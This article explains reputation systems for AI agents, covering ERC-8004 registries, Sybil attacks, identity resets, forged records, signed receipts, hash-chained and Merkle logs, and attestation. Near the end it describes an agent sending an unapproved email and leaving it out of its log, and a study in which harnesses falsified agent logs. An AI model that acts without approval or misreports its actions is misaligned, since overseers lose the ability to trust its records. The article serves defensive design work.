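# Reputation and trust-scoring systems for AI agents: making behavioural records hard to reset or forge

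## What a reputation system for AI agents is and why one is wanted

A reputation system for AI agents is a shared record of how software agents have behaved in past dealings, with a method for using that record to judge future ones. People who buy from strangers online have used similar systems since the 1990s. Newer proposals apply the idea to markets where software acts for both buyer and seller. They use cryptography to protect the record because these markets often have no central company to look after it.

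Suppose a furniture maker needs a 60-page assembly manual translated into Polish and has an AI agent buy the translation. In a public directory, the agent finds five translation agents, each from a different firm that the furniture maker has never dealt with. All five promise the same thing, at prices from $150 to $400. Nobody at the furniture maker reads Polish, so the company cannot judge the work on delivery. It may learn that the translation was bad only when a customer follows the manual and assembles a wardrobe incorrectly.

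In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three grounds for trusting a counterparty (the other party to a dealing): direct knowledge of it, a third party that vouches for it, and inference from its behaviour over time. The furniture maker has no direct knowledge of the five firms and, on the open internet, nobody to vouch for them, so it has to judge them by their past behaviour, which it can do only if somebody has recorded it.

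Purchases like this one are still uncommon. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts, as PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), but the marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another by design. Agents do make many tiny payments. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gathered 66 million agent transactions from 16 blockchains over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. A buyer can afford to lose nine cents finding out that a seller is useless. Reputation is needed more for jobs like the manual, which cost more and are harder to judge. Much of the work on agent reputation is therefore preparation for a market that does not exist yet.

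Software from strangers can also do harm. *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026) cites searches of public collections of "skills", add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. Researchers found that between 12 and 20 per cent of the skills in these collections were intentionally harmful.

### What a signature proves

An agent here is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks and deals with others without a human approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that others could hold to account. Its operator is whoever runs it and can change its model, instructions or tools. One company often fills both roles, but if a furniture maker rents its purchasing agent from a software supplier, the furniture maker is the principal and the supplier is the operator.

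Each agent needs an identifier, the name or cryptographic key that its record is attached to. To create a cryptographic key, an operator generates two linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). A digital signature is a string of characters computed from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

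When a translation agent sends a signed offer, the purchasing agent can establish who holds the signing key. It can't tell from the signature whether the seller's last twenty manuals were any good, because a fraudster can also produce a valid signature.

Other tools have the same strength and limit. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one comma in the manual produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. If buyer and seller both sign the hash of the finished translation, neither can later claim that the text was different. A public ledger is a list that anyone can read and that no single party can rewrite unnoticed, because many independent computers each keep a copy. Blockchains are the usual form. An attestation is a signed statement about an agent or an event, which lets others check who made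 it and whether it has been altered. A receipt is an attestation about one completed job.

All of these protect a statement from tampering after it is made, but they do not make it true. If a reviewer signs a false review and posts it to a public ledger, the ledger preserves the false review unaltered. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) makes a more general version of this point with an economic model in which one program sets a seller's prices and another decides a buyer's purchases. In the model, verification can restore trade that distrust had blocked, but only when it covers the claim the two sides dispute. The furniture maker doubts the quality of the Polish, so verifying who sent the offer would not resolve its doubt.

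### Informing a choice and deterring misconduct

A record of past conduct can help a buyer choose a seller. The purchasing agent sees that one seller has delivered 290 good manuals out of 300, and hires it. The same record can deter misconduct, because the seller's operator knows that later buyers will see a botched job and hire someone else.

These two jobs can be separated. Some older research on software agents aimed only at informing. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014), for example, assumes that each agent has a fixed character, which rewards and penalties do not change, so the only task is to tell good agents from bad. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, focus on deterrence. They treat reputation as capital, an asset that brings in future business and that its owner can lose by cheating.

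Suppose a manual pays $200 and careful work costs the seller $120, leaving a profit of $80. A seller that sends back gibberish at no cost keeps the full $200, which is $120 more than it would earn honestly. If it then loses two later jobs because of the bad review, it forgoes $160 in profit and is worse off for cheating. If it loses only one, it forgoes $80 and still comes out ahead. Deterrence therefore depends on how much later business depends on the record. It works on the operator and the principal, who collect the money, regardless of what happens inside the software.

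A record can help buyers predict an agent's work only if the system behind the identifier stays roughly the same, while deterring bad work requires the party that profits to stay the same. Suppose an operator with a record of 290 well-translated manuals replaces the underlying model with a cheaper one. Buyers can now infer little from the old record about the next manual, but the operator still has a valuable record to lose. If the operator instead keeps the software and lists it under a new key, the agent will translate exactly as it did before, but buyers can't know that, and the operator escapes any penalty attached to the old record.

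### Identifier, record, scoring rule, decision

Any reputation system, whether for people or for software, has four parts. Considering them separately helps, because a defence that protects one part may leave another unprotected.

| Part | What it is | In the translation job | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The name or key that carries the record | The public key of a translation agent | The operator drops it and makes another |
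| Behavioural record | The stored history of what the agent did and how counterparties judged it | 300 receipts, each with a buyer's verdict | Some jobs never took place, or the bad ones are missing |
| Scoring rule | The calculation that turns the record into a number or grade, the reputation score | The share of good jobs, adjusted for how many there were | Ten verdicts from one controller count as ten |
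| Decision | What a counterparty does with the score | Hire, decline, or pay only half in advance | The buyer risks more than the score can support |

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a system that has the first three parts. Cairn gives each agent one canonical identity, so that reports from separate observers are collected together. Observers rate the agent against a written rubric. The scoring rule is a Beta model, a type of statistical estimate, and gives older reports less weight.

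The simplest rule in that family, without the fading, starts every agent off with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one. An agent with g good jobs out of n then scores (g + 1)/(n + 2). Under a plain percentage, a newcomer with three good jobs out of three scores 100 per cent, ahead of a veteran with 290 out of 300, who scores 96.7. Under the Beta rule, the newcomer scores 4/5, or 80 per cent, and the veteran 291/302, or 96.4. Gatta and colleagues' model also takes the amount of evidence into account. In it, an agent attracts more business as its reputation rises and as the evidence behind that reputation grows, which they call maturity.

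Even when a seller has a good score, the buyer must still decide how much to risk. A purchasing agent might pay an unknown seller for five pages first, or withhold payment until a second agent has checked the text. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent that converts a public score directly into a payment can risk an arbitrarily large sum, because nothing in the reputation mechanism caps the loss.

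### Resetting and forging a record

An identity reset, which the older literature calls whitewashing, means abandoning an identifier with a bad reputation and returning under a new one. For example, a translation agent might take $200 in advance from each of twenty buyers and deliver nothing. Its operator could then generate a new key the same afternoon and list the same software under another name. The operator keeps the $4,000, and the twenty bad reviews stay attached to a key that nobody uses any more. Whether this is profitable in the long run depends on how buyers treat newcomers.

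In a Sybil attack, one controller uses many identities to gain influence. Reid and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that acquires four identities, A to D. It uses A, B and C to report good dealings with D, so a buyer who looks up D finds what appear to be three satisfied customers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of public agent registries on three blockchains, found this kind of manipulation to be widespread on all three.

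A forged track record is a history of good work that never took place. A forger can create one using Sybil identities, but doesn't need them. Two real, separate firms could each sign receipts for translations the other never did, and every signature would be valid.

Defences against resetting and forging can conflict. If buyers respond to resets by distrusting every newcomer, a new identifier loses most of its appeal, but a convincing false history becomes more valuable because it lets a newcomer skip the period of distrust.

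### What online marketplaces already taught, and what agents change

Online marketplaces have long faced these attacks. Buyers on eBay have rated sellers as positive, neutral or negative for more than two decades, and sellers there and elsewhere have bought false praise, retaliated against critics and reopened under new names. Marketplaces coped partly because companies ran them. As Gatta and colleagues point out, a platform operator can suspend an account, keep its transaction history, and require business credentials or a verified means of payment before letting anyone trade. On an open network where anyone can create a key, no one can do this for the whole market.

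Agents are also much easier to multiply than human sellers. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent from its instances, each of which runs for a particular user with its own history, memory and tools. Instances of the same agent can behave differently, so a record earned by one may mislead a buyer who hires another, a problem that marketplaces rarely faced. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes bad actors running swarms of cloned or model-swapped agents to avoid reputation systems.

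The speed of AI agents makes these problems worse. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. A dishonest human translator might cheat a handful of clients before other clients hear about it, whereas an agent can accept thousands of orders in the time one buyer takes to open a translated file.

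Riley, who directs a non-profit that runs a registry of trusted data recipients, sees less that is new in agents. He says they clearly bring more speed and less friction, but responsibilities stay the same because someone still ships the software and a user still authorises it to handle data. He is right about who should answer for an agent, but his view is less persuasive about records, because an agent can be copied a thousand times overnight and a human seller cannot.

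### Four views of what a record should rest on

Supporters of open public registries want to let anyone list an agent and let its counterparties post feedback. Each buyer would then decide whose feedback to count. ERC-8004, a proposed standard with registries live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, takes this approach.

Others want to base a record on proof of what happened, such as receipts that both sides sign, logs that expose any deletion, or reports in which secure hardware identifies the software it was running. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a study of open registries, also recommends tying each piece of feedback to a verifiable interaction.

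Others think an agent's record matters less than the person or company behind the agent. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to legal identities, much as licence plates and registries link cars to drivers. The link could be open only to authorised parties, for instance when a buyer sues.

The most sceptical view is that agents built on language models change too much to have a reputation. According to *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), the underlying models keep no state between uses, developers add external memory to imitate continuity, and the same request can still produce inconsistent answers. Buyers who accept this view can turn to other protections. The researchers Hu and Rong, cited in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), list reputation as only one of six bases for trust between agents. The others include proof, stake (money that an agent forfeits if it cheats) and constraint (limits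 on what an agent can do).

Much of the disagreement is over facts that somebody could check. The camps disagree about whether an operator can always abandon a bad record, or whether deposits, suspicion of newcomers or a legal identity can prevent this. They disagree about how much of the feedback in open registries is false, and whether anyone can make forgery cost more than it earns. They also disagree about whether a good record predicts how an agent will do on its next job, whether keeping records makes agents behave better, and whether a record earned in one organisation should count in another, where the work and standards may be different.

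## The case for open public registries of feedback

The most developed plan for an open registry is ERC-8004, a draft standard for applications on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. Marco De Rossi of the wallet maker MetaMask, Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation and Jordan Ellis of Google proposed it on 13 August 2025. Erik Reppel of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase also worked on the design. The plan has separate registries for identities, feedback and independent checks. The identity and feedback registries, which opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, now run on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy.

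### Why a shared registry

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) starts from a gap in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google began for messages between agents. An agent can use A2A to advertise its skills, accept a task and report on progress, but the protocol assumes that the two sides already trust each other. That assumption is reasonable inside one company, but it doesn't help a furniture maker choose among five unfamiliar translation sellers.

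A private company could solve this by running a marketplace, as Amazon and the app stores do. De Rossi objects in DL News' *How Ethereum’s AI push can counter ‘menace’ of tech giants* that such companies then "basically decide who I can reach out to". He says Amazon owns its reviews and can remove them, whereas in an open registry "all the signals are public".

De Rossi also wants to avoid a market split into separate app stores. A seller that leaves a private marketplace usually loses its reviews, but with a common format it can keep its ratings. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* describes a catalogue whose users award one to five stars. The catalogue publishes these to the registry as 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and any other catalogue can use them to rank the same agents. In *Ethereum could be the ultimate app store for AI agents*, De Rossi told Blockworks that probably only the US government,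 which he mentioned with a laugh, or "infrastructure owned by nobody" could provide such common ground.

The best argument for open registries may be that they let anyone calculate competing scores from the same feedback. A competitor that thinks Amazon ranks sellers badly can't copy Amazon's reviews to build a better ranking, but it could if the reviews were in a public registry. Catalogues of agents could still become gatekeepers, because most buyers will look only at the first page of a popular one. However, an agent that one catalogue hides stays in the registry, where others can find and list it.

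"Owned by nobody" needs some qualification. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library that connects to the registries, lists the feedback program as ReputationRegistryUpgradeable. By programmers' convention, "Upgradeable" means that somebody can replace the code after launch, and whoever can do so has a power over the registry that ordinary users don't have.

### Listing an agent

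Each registry is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs when someone sends it a valid request. The owner of a translation agent lists it by calling the identity contract, which creates a token with the next free number, say 731. The token uses the same format as NFTs, which are collectible digital items, so the owner can transfer it with ordinary wallet software. A buyer of the token also acquires the agent's record. The token number, the blockchain and the contract's address together uniquely identify the agent.

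The token holds a link to a registration file, which is usually stored outside the blockchain. The owner uses the file to name the agent, describe what it does and list the addresses where other software can reach it. The owner can also state which kinds of evidence the agent offers: client feedback, re-checking by others, or reports from secure hardware. If the owner leaves this blank, the listing only helps buyers find the agent.

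An owner can authorise other blockchain addresses to manage the listing. The standard calls these addresses "operators", although they need not belong to whoever runs the agent. The listing also includes a wallet address for payments, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes. The owner can change this address only with a signature from the new wallet, and the contract clears it when the token has a new owner, so that customers don't keep paying the previous one.

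A listing, like a signed offer, doesn't show that agent 731 can translate Polish. The version of the standard on Ethereum's site in about October 2025 acknowledges this.

The namespace is also not fully shared, because each blockchain has its own copy of the registries. Singh notes that an agent with a long record on the Base network starts from zero on Arbitrum. An owner can list the agent's other registrations in its file, but nobody verifies them.

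### What a rating contains

Anyone with an Ethereum wallet can rate an agent. The table shows a rating from a monitoring service that checked how often the translation agent was reachable.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The number on the agent's token | 731 |
| Rater | The address that sent the rating | The monitoring service's wallet |
| Value | A whole number, positive or negative | 9977 |
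| Decimals | How many digits come after the decimal point | 2 |
| First tag | What the number measures | uptime |
| Second tag | A further label, if the rater wants one | month |

Software reads the rating by dividing the value by 10 raised to the number of decimals, so a value of 9977 with two decimals is 99.77 per cent. A trading agent that lost 3.2 per cent would get a value of −32 with one decimal. The rater can add a link to a longer report and a hash of it, but the hash does not keep the report available, so the evidence is lost if the rater's website closes.

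The contract takes the rater's address from the transaction. Nobody can therefore post a rating in another wallet's name without that wallet's private key, as Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* explains. Quicknode sells access to blockchains and runs a public search tool for the registry.

Raters may write anything in the tags, which lets each trade develop its own measures but makes averages across different tags meaningless. For example, averaging a quality rating of 87 with a response time of 560 milliseconds gives 323.5. Quicknode deals with this by counting only approved tags, and only values between 0 and 100, in its score.

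The contract's summary function returns the number of ratings and their average. The October 2025 version let a reader average everyone's ratings, with a note that the result could be manipulated. The current version requires the reader to list the raters to include. Suppose agent 731 has 40 quality ratings. Thirty-six are perfect scores from unknown wallets, and four are from reviewers the furniture maker trusts, who gave 80, 70, 60 and 50. The average is 96.5 across all 40 ratings and 65 across the four trusted ones.

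The contract blocks ratings from an agent's owner and from addresses the owner has authorised, but the owner can get round this by rating from a second wallet.

A rater can revoke a rating but can't erase it. The contract marks the rating as revoked and leaves it visible to everyone. Quicknode leaves revoked ratings out of its averages but lowers an agent's reliability score if many of the ratings it received have been revoked. That seems risky, because a competitor could post ratings and revoke them to lower the score. Anyone can also reply to a rating, so a seller could, for instance, show that it gave a refund.

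### One job from search to review

The furniture maker's purchasing agent starts with a catalogue, because the blockchain holds only links to the agents' descriptions. The catalogue's software has already read the registration files and lists five agents that translate into Polish. The purchasing agent checks their ratings from reviewers it trusts, then contacts agent 731 through A2A and agrees on a price of $200.

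The purchasing agent can pay without an account with the seller by using x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase developed. The protocol is named after 402, the web's code for "payment required", and RNWY, a company that scores agents, describes it as a revival of that code. When the agent requests the translation, the seller's server replies with code 402 and the price. The agent then signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* describes services called facilitators, which sellers can use to verify the payment and then settle it on the blockchain.

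When the manual arrives, the purchasing agent posts a rating. The rating can link to a proof-of-payment file that lists the two wallets' addresses, the blockchain and the transaction's reference number. A later buyer can look up the transaction and confirm that money moved from the reviewer to the seller.

*ERC-8004* does not require proof of payment. According to the proposal's public discussion, a requirement was considered and rejected because some services are free, and some payments happen elsewhere or cover several jobs at once. Another reason was to avoid tying the registry to one payment system.

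The contract accepts several ratings from the same wallet, so the agent can rate the speed of delivery at once and add a quality rating months later, when customers have built their wardrobes. Buyers may not return to add the later rating, though.

By then the seller has had its $200 for months. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an escrow for jobs like this. The buyer puts $200 into a smart contract and names an evaluator, such as a reviewing agent that reads Polish. Once the seller has submitted the translation, only the evaluator can release the money or return it to the buyer. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund. The buyer can't simply take the money back after receiving the work, but a seller that did the job well goes unpaid if the evaluator never responds.

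Crapis and colleagues recommend that the escrow also write to the feedback registry. A completed job would count in the seller's favour, and a rejected one would usually count against the seller, depending on who rejected it and why. Such a rating is more informative than a bare score because somebody put money at risk on the job. However, its reliability depends on the evaluator, and the proposal allows the buyer to be the evaluator.

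### Why the authors put so little on the blockchain

The August 2025 version of *ERC-8004* recorded on the blockchain only that an agent had authorised a particular client to rate it. The client published the rating itself in a file elsewhere. The reasons given in the proposal's discussion were that nobody would decide whom to trust from one rating, and that combining many ratings, with more weight for better reviewers, is hard to do in a smart contract. Each entry on the blockchain also costs a fee.

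Other developers replied that smart contracts would then be unable to use the ratings, because a contract can't open a file on a website. An escrow contract, for example, couldn't demand a larger safeguard from a badly rated seller. The authors gave way, and contracts can now read a rating's value, its decimals, its tags and whether the rater has revoked it. The link to the longer report goes into a cheaper log that only outside software can read.

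By design, the contracts do not calculate an official score. One contributor to the discussion warned that reducing everything to a single number would encourage monopoly. Another pointed out that trust depends on who is trusting whom, and for what. A law firm and a furniture maker might want different things from the same translator, and each can choose a scoring service that suits it.

They left deposits out for a similar reason, since a single rule would suit few agents. But they did not find a way to keep agents' dealings private. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that the records that make an agent accountable also show its competitors whom it deals with.

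### Stronger checks for costlier mistakes

De Rossi and colleagues want "security proportional to value at risk", with examples that run from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. Past customers' ratings are enough for pizza, since a wrong order loses the customer only a few dollars. They think the work itself should be checked when someone could lose far more, as with a wrong diagnosis.

The third registry, for validation, is designed to record such checks. The seller's side files a request that names a validator and links to the job's inputs and outputs, with a hash that reveals any later change to them. The validator posts a result from 0 to 100 and can update it later, for instance from provisional to final. It might run the job again, with its own money at stake if it reports falsely, or check a signed report from secure hardware about which software did the work, or check a mathematical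 proof that a particular AI model produced the output. The registry stores the result whichever method the validator uses, and leaves the validator's pay and any penalties to others.

Since the seller chooses the validator, a buyer still has to decide whether that validator deserves trust. A seller could name a friend.

The main networks don't have this registry yet. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed it only on test networks, where the tokens have no value, while a working group was finishing the part that deals with secure hardware. In September 2026, Singh reported that its developers had withdrawn it for rework and that the standard as a whole was still a draft. Buyers who want work checked must arrange the checks through separate companies. The official system offers client feedback, which its designers consider suitable for cheap jobs, but not the registry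 they designed for expensive ones.

### The authors' own warnings about false reviews

The registry was never presented as a way to stop Sybil attacks. In the October 2025 text, an agent still had to authorise each client before the client could rate it, and the text warned that this was only a partial defence against spam. A seller could authorise its own extra wallets as clients.

This defence no longer exists. The first version required both sides to register and the seller to authorise the rating. The October version dropped the registration requirement for clients, and the current version drops the authorisation requirement too. Both changes make it easier for honest reviewers to leave feedback, and the second stops sellers from blocking a customer's rating by withholding permission. However, the changes also let someone who has never dealt with an agent praise or attack it.

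Proponents of open registries expect other people to filter the ratings. In AlphaGrowth's *Building Trust in the AI Agent Economy with ERC-8004* (2026), a member of the Ethereum Foundation's AI team acknowledged that the ERC-8004 standard only records feedback and does not prevent manipulation, and added that ordinary review sites have plenty of fake reviews too. He expects services called watchtowers to examine who left each rating and what else that wallet has done. Watchtowers would also run their own tests of agents and publish the results. Quicknode already gives less weight to ratings from wallets with little history, though a patient attacker can let wallets age before using them.

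This means the buyer has to judge reviewers instead of sellers, which is some progress because the furniture maker may hire a given translator only once but could rely on the same reviewer for years and learn how good that reviewer's ratings are.

The approach should work best for qualities that are cheap to test. A watchtower can check every hour whether thousands of agents respond, at almost no cost. Judging whether a 60-page manual is in good Polish requires a competent reader, who will probably want to be paid. De Rossi and colleagues listed incentives for feedback among possible additions in August 2025, but reviewers still earn nothing from the registry for posting ratings.

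## The case for records backed by proof of what happened

An open registry stores whatever counterparties choose to say about an agent. Supporters of evidence-based records think these opinions are too easy to fake, so they want records to consist of facts a stranger can check, such as which job took place, who took part and which files changed hands. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found widespread manipulation in the existing registries, which gives their view some support.

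### A receipt that both sides sign

The basic piece of evidence is a receipt for one job. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, by the pseudonymous developer xkumakichi (2026), proposes a format with nine signed fields. For the furniture maker's manual, they would hold the identifiers of the buyer and the seller, the name of the service, a hash of the English text, a hash of the Polish text, whether the job succeeded, the type of failure if it didn't, how long the work took and when it ended. The seller's agent signs these fields and sends them to the purchasing agent, which adds its own signature. Because the receipt holds only hashes of the texts, the furniture maker can later prove which translation it received without making the manual public.

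The buyer's signature stops the seller from inventing a job for a named customer. It shows that the buyer accepted the receipt as a record of the job but, as xkumakichi notes, the buyer may not have checked the result.

With most software for monitoring agents, the agent or the company running it keeps the log. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that this lets a faulty or dishonest agent report on itself. In Sello, the protocol Figuera proposes, the outside service that the agent calls signs the receipt. Creating a 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, so computing time is hardly an obstacle. Motivation is a bigger obstacle, since Figuera reports that no service had adopted Sello and that services had no reason of their own to do so.

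Sello also encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. This suits a firm that wants to know what its own agent did. But a buyer choosing a seller would have to ask the seller to unlock the receipts, and the seller would decide which ones to unlock.

### Numbering and chaining the receipts

A seller that can choose which receipts to show will leave out the bad ones. The usual defence is to number the receipts and include in each one a hash of the previous one, forming a hash chain. TrustChain, a design for recording dealings between two parties, works this way. In the version that *XChange* (2020) describes, each entry points back to the previous entries of both parties, so everyone's chains interlock. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) extends the design to AI agents. Each side adds its half of the receipt to its own chain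 and keeps a copy of the other half.

Suppose agent 731, the translation seller, shows the furniture maker receipts 1 to 40 without number 17. The numbers jump from 16 to 18, and receipt 18 contains the hash of a receipt that the seller hasn't shown. The seller could hide the gap by renumbering the later receipts and signing them again. But the customers from jobs 18 to 40 hold 23 copies with the original numbers and the seller's original signatures, and any one of them would expose the change.

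Iftode penalises the gap through an integrity score, which is the share of an agent's chain that comes before the first break. Agent 731 has shown 39 receipts, 16 of them before the break, so it scores 16/39, or 0.41. The formula for overall trust multiplies the agent's other scores by this number.

The gap doesn't show what the missing receipt contained. Receipt 17 may record a ruined manual, or the seller may have lost the file. Iftode's rule penalises the seller in either case, which seems fair because an honest seller can usually get a copy from the customer.

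The newest receipts are easier to hide than older ones. If job 40 went badly, the seller can show receipts 1 to 39, and the chain will look complete. To catch this, a buyer has to learn how long the chain is from someone other than the seller.

### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log can supply that information, and the internet already has large ones. Browsers confirm that they have reached the right website by checking its certificate, a statement signed by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority gives a certificate to the wrong party, an impostor can pose as the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes public logs of certificates. Anyone can monitor these logs, so a site's owner can watch for certificates they never requested.

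These logs use a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. In a log with four receipts, the operator hashes each receipt to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. Hashing h12 with h34 gives the root, a short string that depends on every receipt in the log. The operator signs and publishes the root.

To prove that receipt 3 is in the log, the operator sends the buyer h4 and h12. The buyer hashes receipt 3, combines that hash with h4 to get h34, and then combines h12 with h34. If the final hash matches the published root, the log contains the receipt. In a log of a million receipts, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

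A similar proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose four more receipts arrive, with a combined hash of h5678. The new root is the hash of the old root and h5678. Anyone who kept the old root can ask for h5678, hash the two together and compare the result with the new root. A match means that the first four receipts are still there, unchanged and in the same order. The same method works for logs of other sizes, but they need a few more hashes.

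If agent 731's receipts are in such a log, the furniture maker can look up receipt 40 without the seller's help, but still depends on the log's operator to return everything. As Figuera points out, a proof of inclusion covers only one receipt, so an operator that returns ten receipts and withholds ten others passes every check. A buyer can avoid this problem by downloading the whole log, searching several independent logs, or demanding a signed statement that the results are complete.

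### A second, hidden sequence

Numbering fails if the seller keeps two sequences under one key, which engineers call a fork. Suppose the seller signs receipt 17 with a customer and the job then goes badly. The seller signs another receipt numbered 17 with its next customer, links it to receipt 16 and continues from there. When the furniture maker asks for the records, it sees an unbroken sequence from 1 to 40 in which every signature and hash is correct. The receipt for the bad job exists only in the unhappy customer's files.

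Two different receipts with the same key and number prove the deception, and Iftode's rule then cuts the seller's trust score to zero. But nothing guarantees that anyone will see both receipts, because TrustChain has no single history that all participants agree on, as *A Random Walk based Trust Ranking in Distributed Systems* (2019) notes.

To prevent forks, a log has to accept only one receipt for each key and number, and check that each receipt links to the one before. A log that only prevents deletion would accept both receipts numbered 17. The seller could also leave the bad job out of the log, so customers need to withhold payment until they have proof that their receipt is in it. Their software could check this automatically.

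The log's operator can cheat in the same way. It could keep one tree that includes the unhappy customer's receipt and another that omits it, and show each person the tree that suits the seller. Both would pass every check described so far. Preventing this split view means making sure everybody sees the same root. Figuera relies on witnesses, independent parties that also sign each root. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, publish the roots on a blockchain, which they call anchoring.

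An experiment tested the protections one layer at a time on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions, with attacks at ten positions in the log. The table shows the share of attacks each version detected.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
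| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not reveal changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The researchers could not detect forks until they could compare them with an anchored root.

Anchoring can be cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 actions, with one root per 100 actions, would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They think parties who already agree on a log or a time-stamping service may not need a blockchain. Somebody also has to store the receipts, because a root is useless in a dispute without the documents behind it.

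### Events that nobody recorded

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can protect the entries in an agent's own log, but Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that they can't establish that the log is complete. Suppose an agent sends two emails with its owner's approval and logs both. If it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out, the log is identical and every signature is still valid. Anyone who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. Since "all approved" would be wrong in one case and "not all approved" would be wrong in the other, the only safe verdict is that the log doesn't show whether every email was approved.

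A clean record is much easier to disprove than to prove. If an agent is claimed to have sent only emails that its owner approved, one unapproved email disproves the claim. Proving it requires a separate record in which any unapproved email would have appeared, such as the log of a mail server that every message must pass through.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the value of keeping a separate record of what coding agents do. The program that connects a model to its tools, called a harness, usually also writes the log. The researchers made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, omitting the model's reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The harness's own hash chain flagged none of them. The researchers also had a separate program record the messages to and from the model and the processes that ran on the computer. In a test with all the rules fixed in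 advance, comparing this record with the harness's log exposed 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs.

A log can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, dropped some of the model's requests from its log in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

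*HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing independent recorders at five points, including an agent's calls to its model and its messages to other agents. The recorders number their entries, so a deletion leaves a gap. They do not capture anything the agent does through other channels.

These findings favour two-sided receipts over logs that agents write about themselves, because the counterparty in a trade is already a second writer. Iftode makes a similar distinction, in which an agent may add entries about actions that involved nobody else, but these entries earn the agent no credit for dealing with others.

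### Checking how the seller did the work

A receipt identifies the files exchanged but not how the seller produced them, so a seller could advertise an expensive model and use a cheap one. Buyers can check which model the seller used in several ways, each with its own drawbacks.

With remote attestation, a secure part of the seller's processor hashes the software the processor is running and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The buyer compares this hash with the hash of the program it expects. To stop the seller from replaying an old signed hash, the buyer can send a fresh random number for the hardware to include in its signature. In *InterSAGE* (2026), two agents challenge each other before they deal, and each signing key is locked in an isolated part of the system.

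Attestation proves which program ran, and the hash would change if the operator altered that program. It requires suitable hardware, trust in the manufacturer and a program that somebody has inspected. If the translation agent sends the manual to a model on another company's servers, a report from the seller's own machine doesn't cover that model.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway through which an agent reaches its tools, but they haven't built this. It would make it harder for the operator to bypass the recorder, though a stolen attestation key would still defeat the check.

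Re-execution, which needs no special chip, means that another party runs the job again with the same model, input and settings, and compares the results. Each check takes about as much computation as the original job, and the checker needs access to the model, which many companies keep private. Language models often choose words partly at random, and different hardware can round numbers differently, so an honest seller may fail an exact comparison. Some jobs can't be repeated safely, because a second run would send an email or make a payment again.

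A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The translation seller would first publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, the numbers that define the model. For each job, it would then produce a proof that this model turned this English text into this Polish text. The buyer wouldn't need to see the weights, trust a chip manufacturer or rerun anything. However, the seller would need far more computation to make the proof than to run the model. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists this overhead as an open problem.

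Because the methods differ so much in cost, a market would probably use a mixture of them. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose tiers of verification that link the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain identity.

### Proof of execution is not proof of quality

The most serious objection to evidence-based records is that every one of these checks could pass and the Polish translation could still be wrong. For example, the seller could run the advertised model on the right manual, and the model could translate "tighten" as "loosen".

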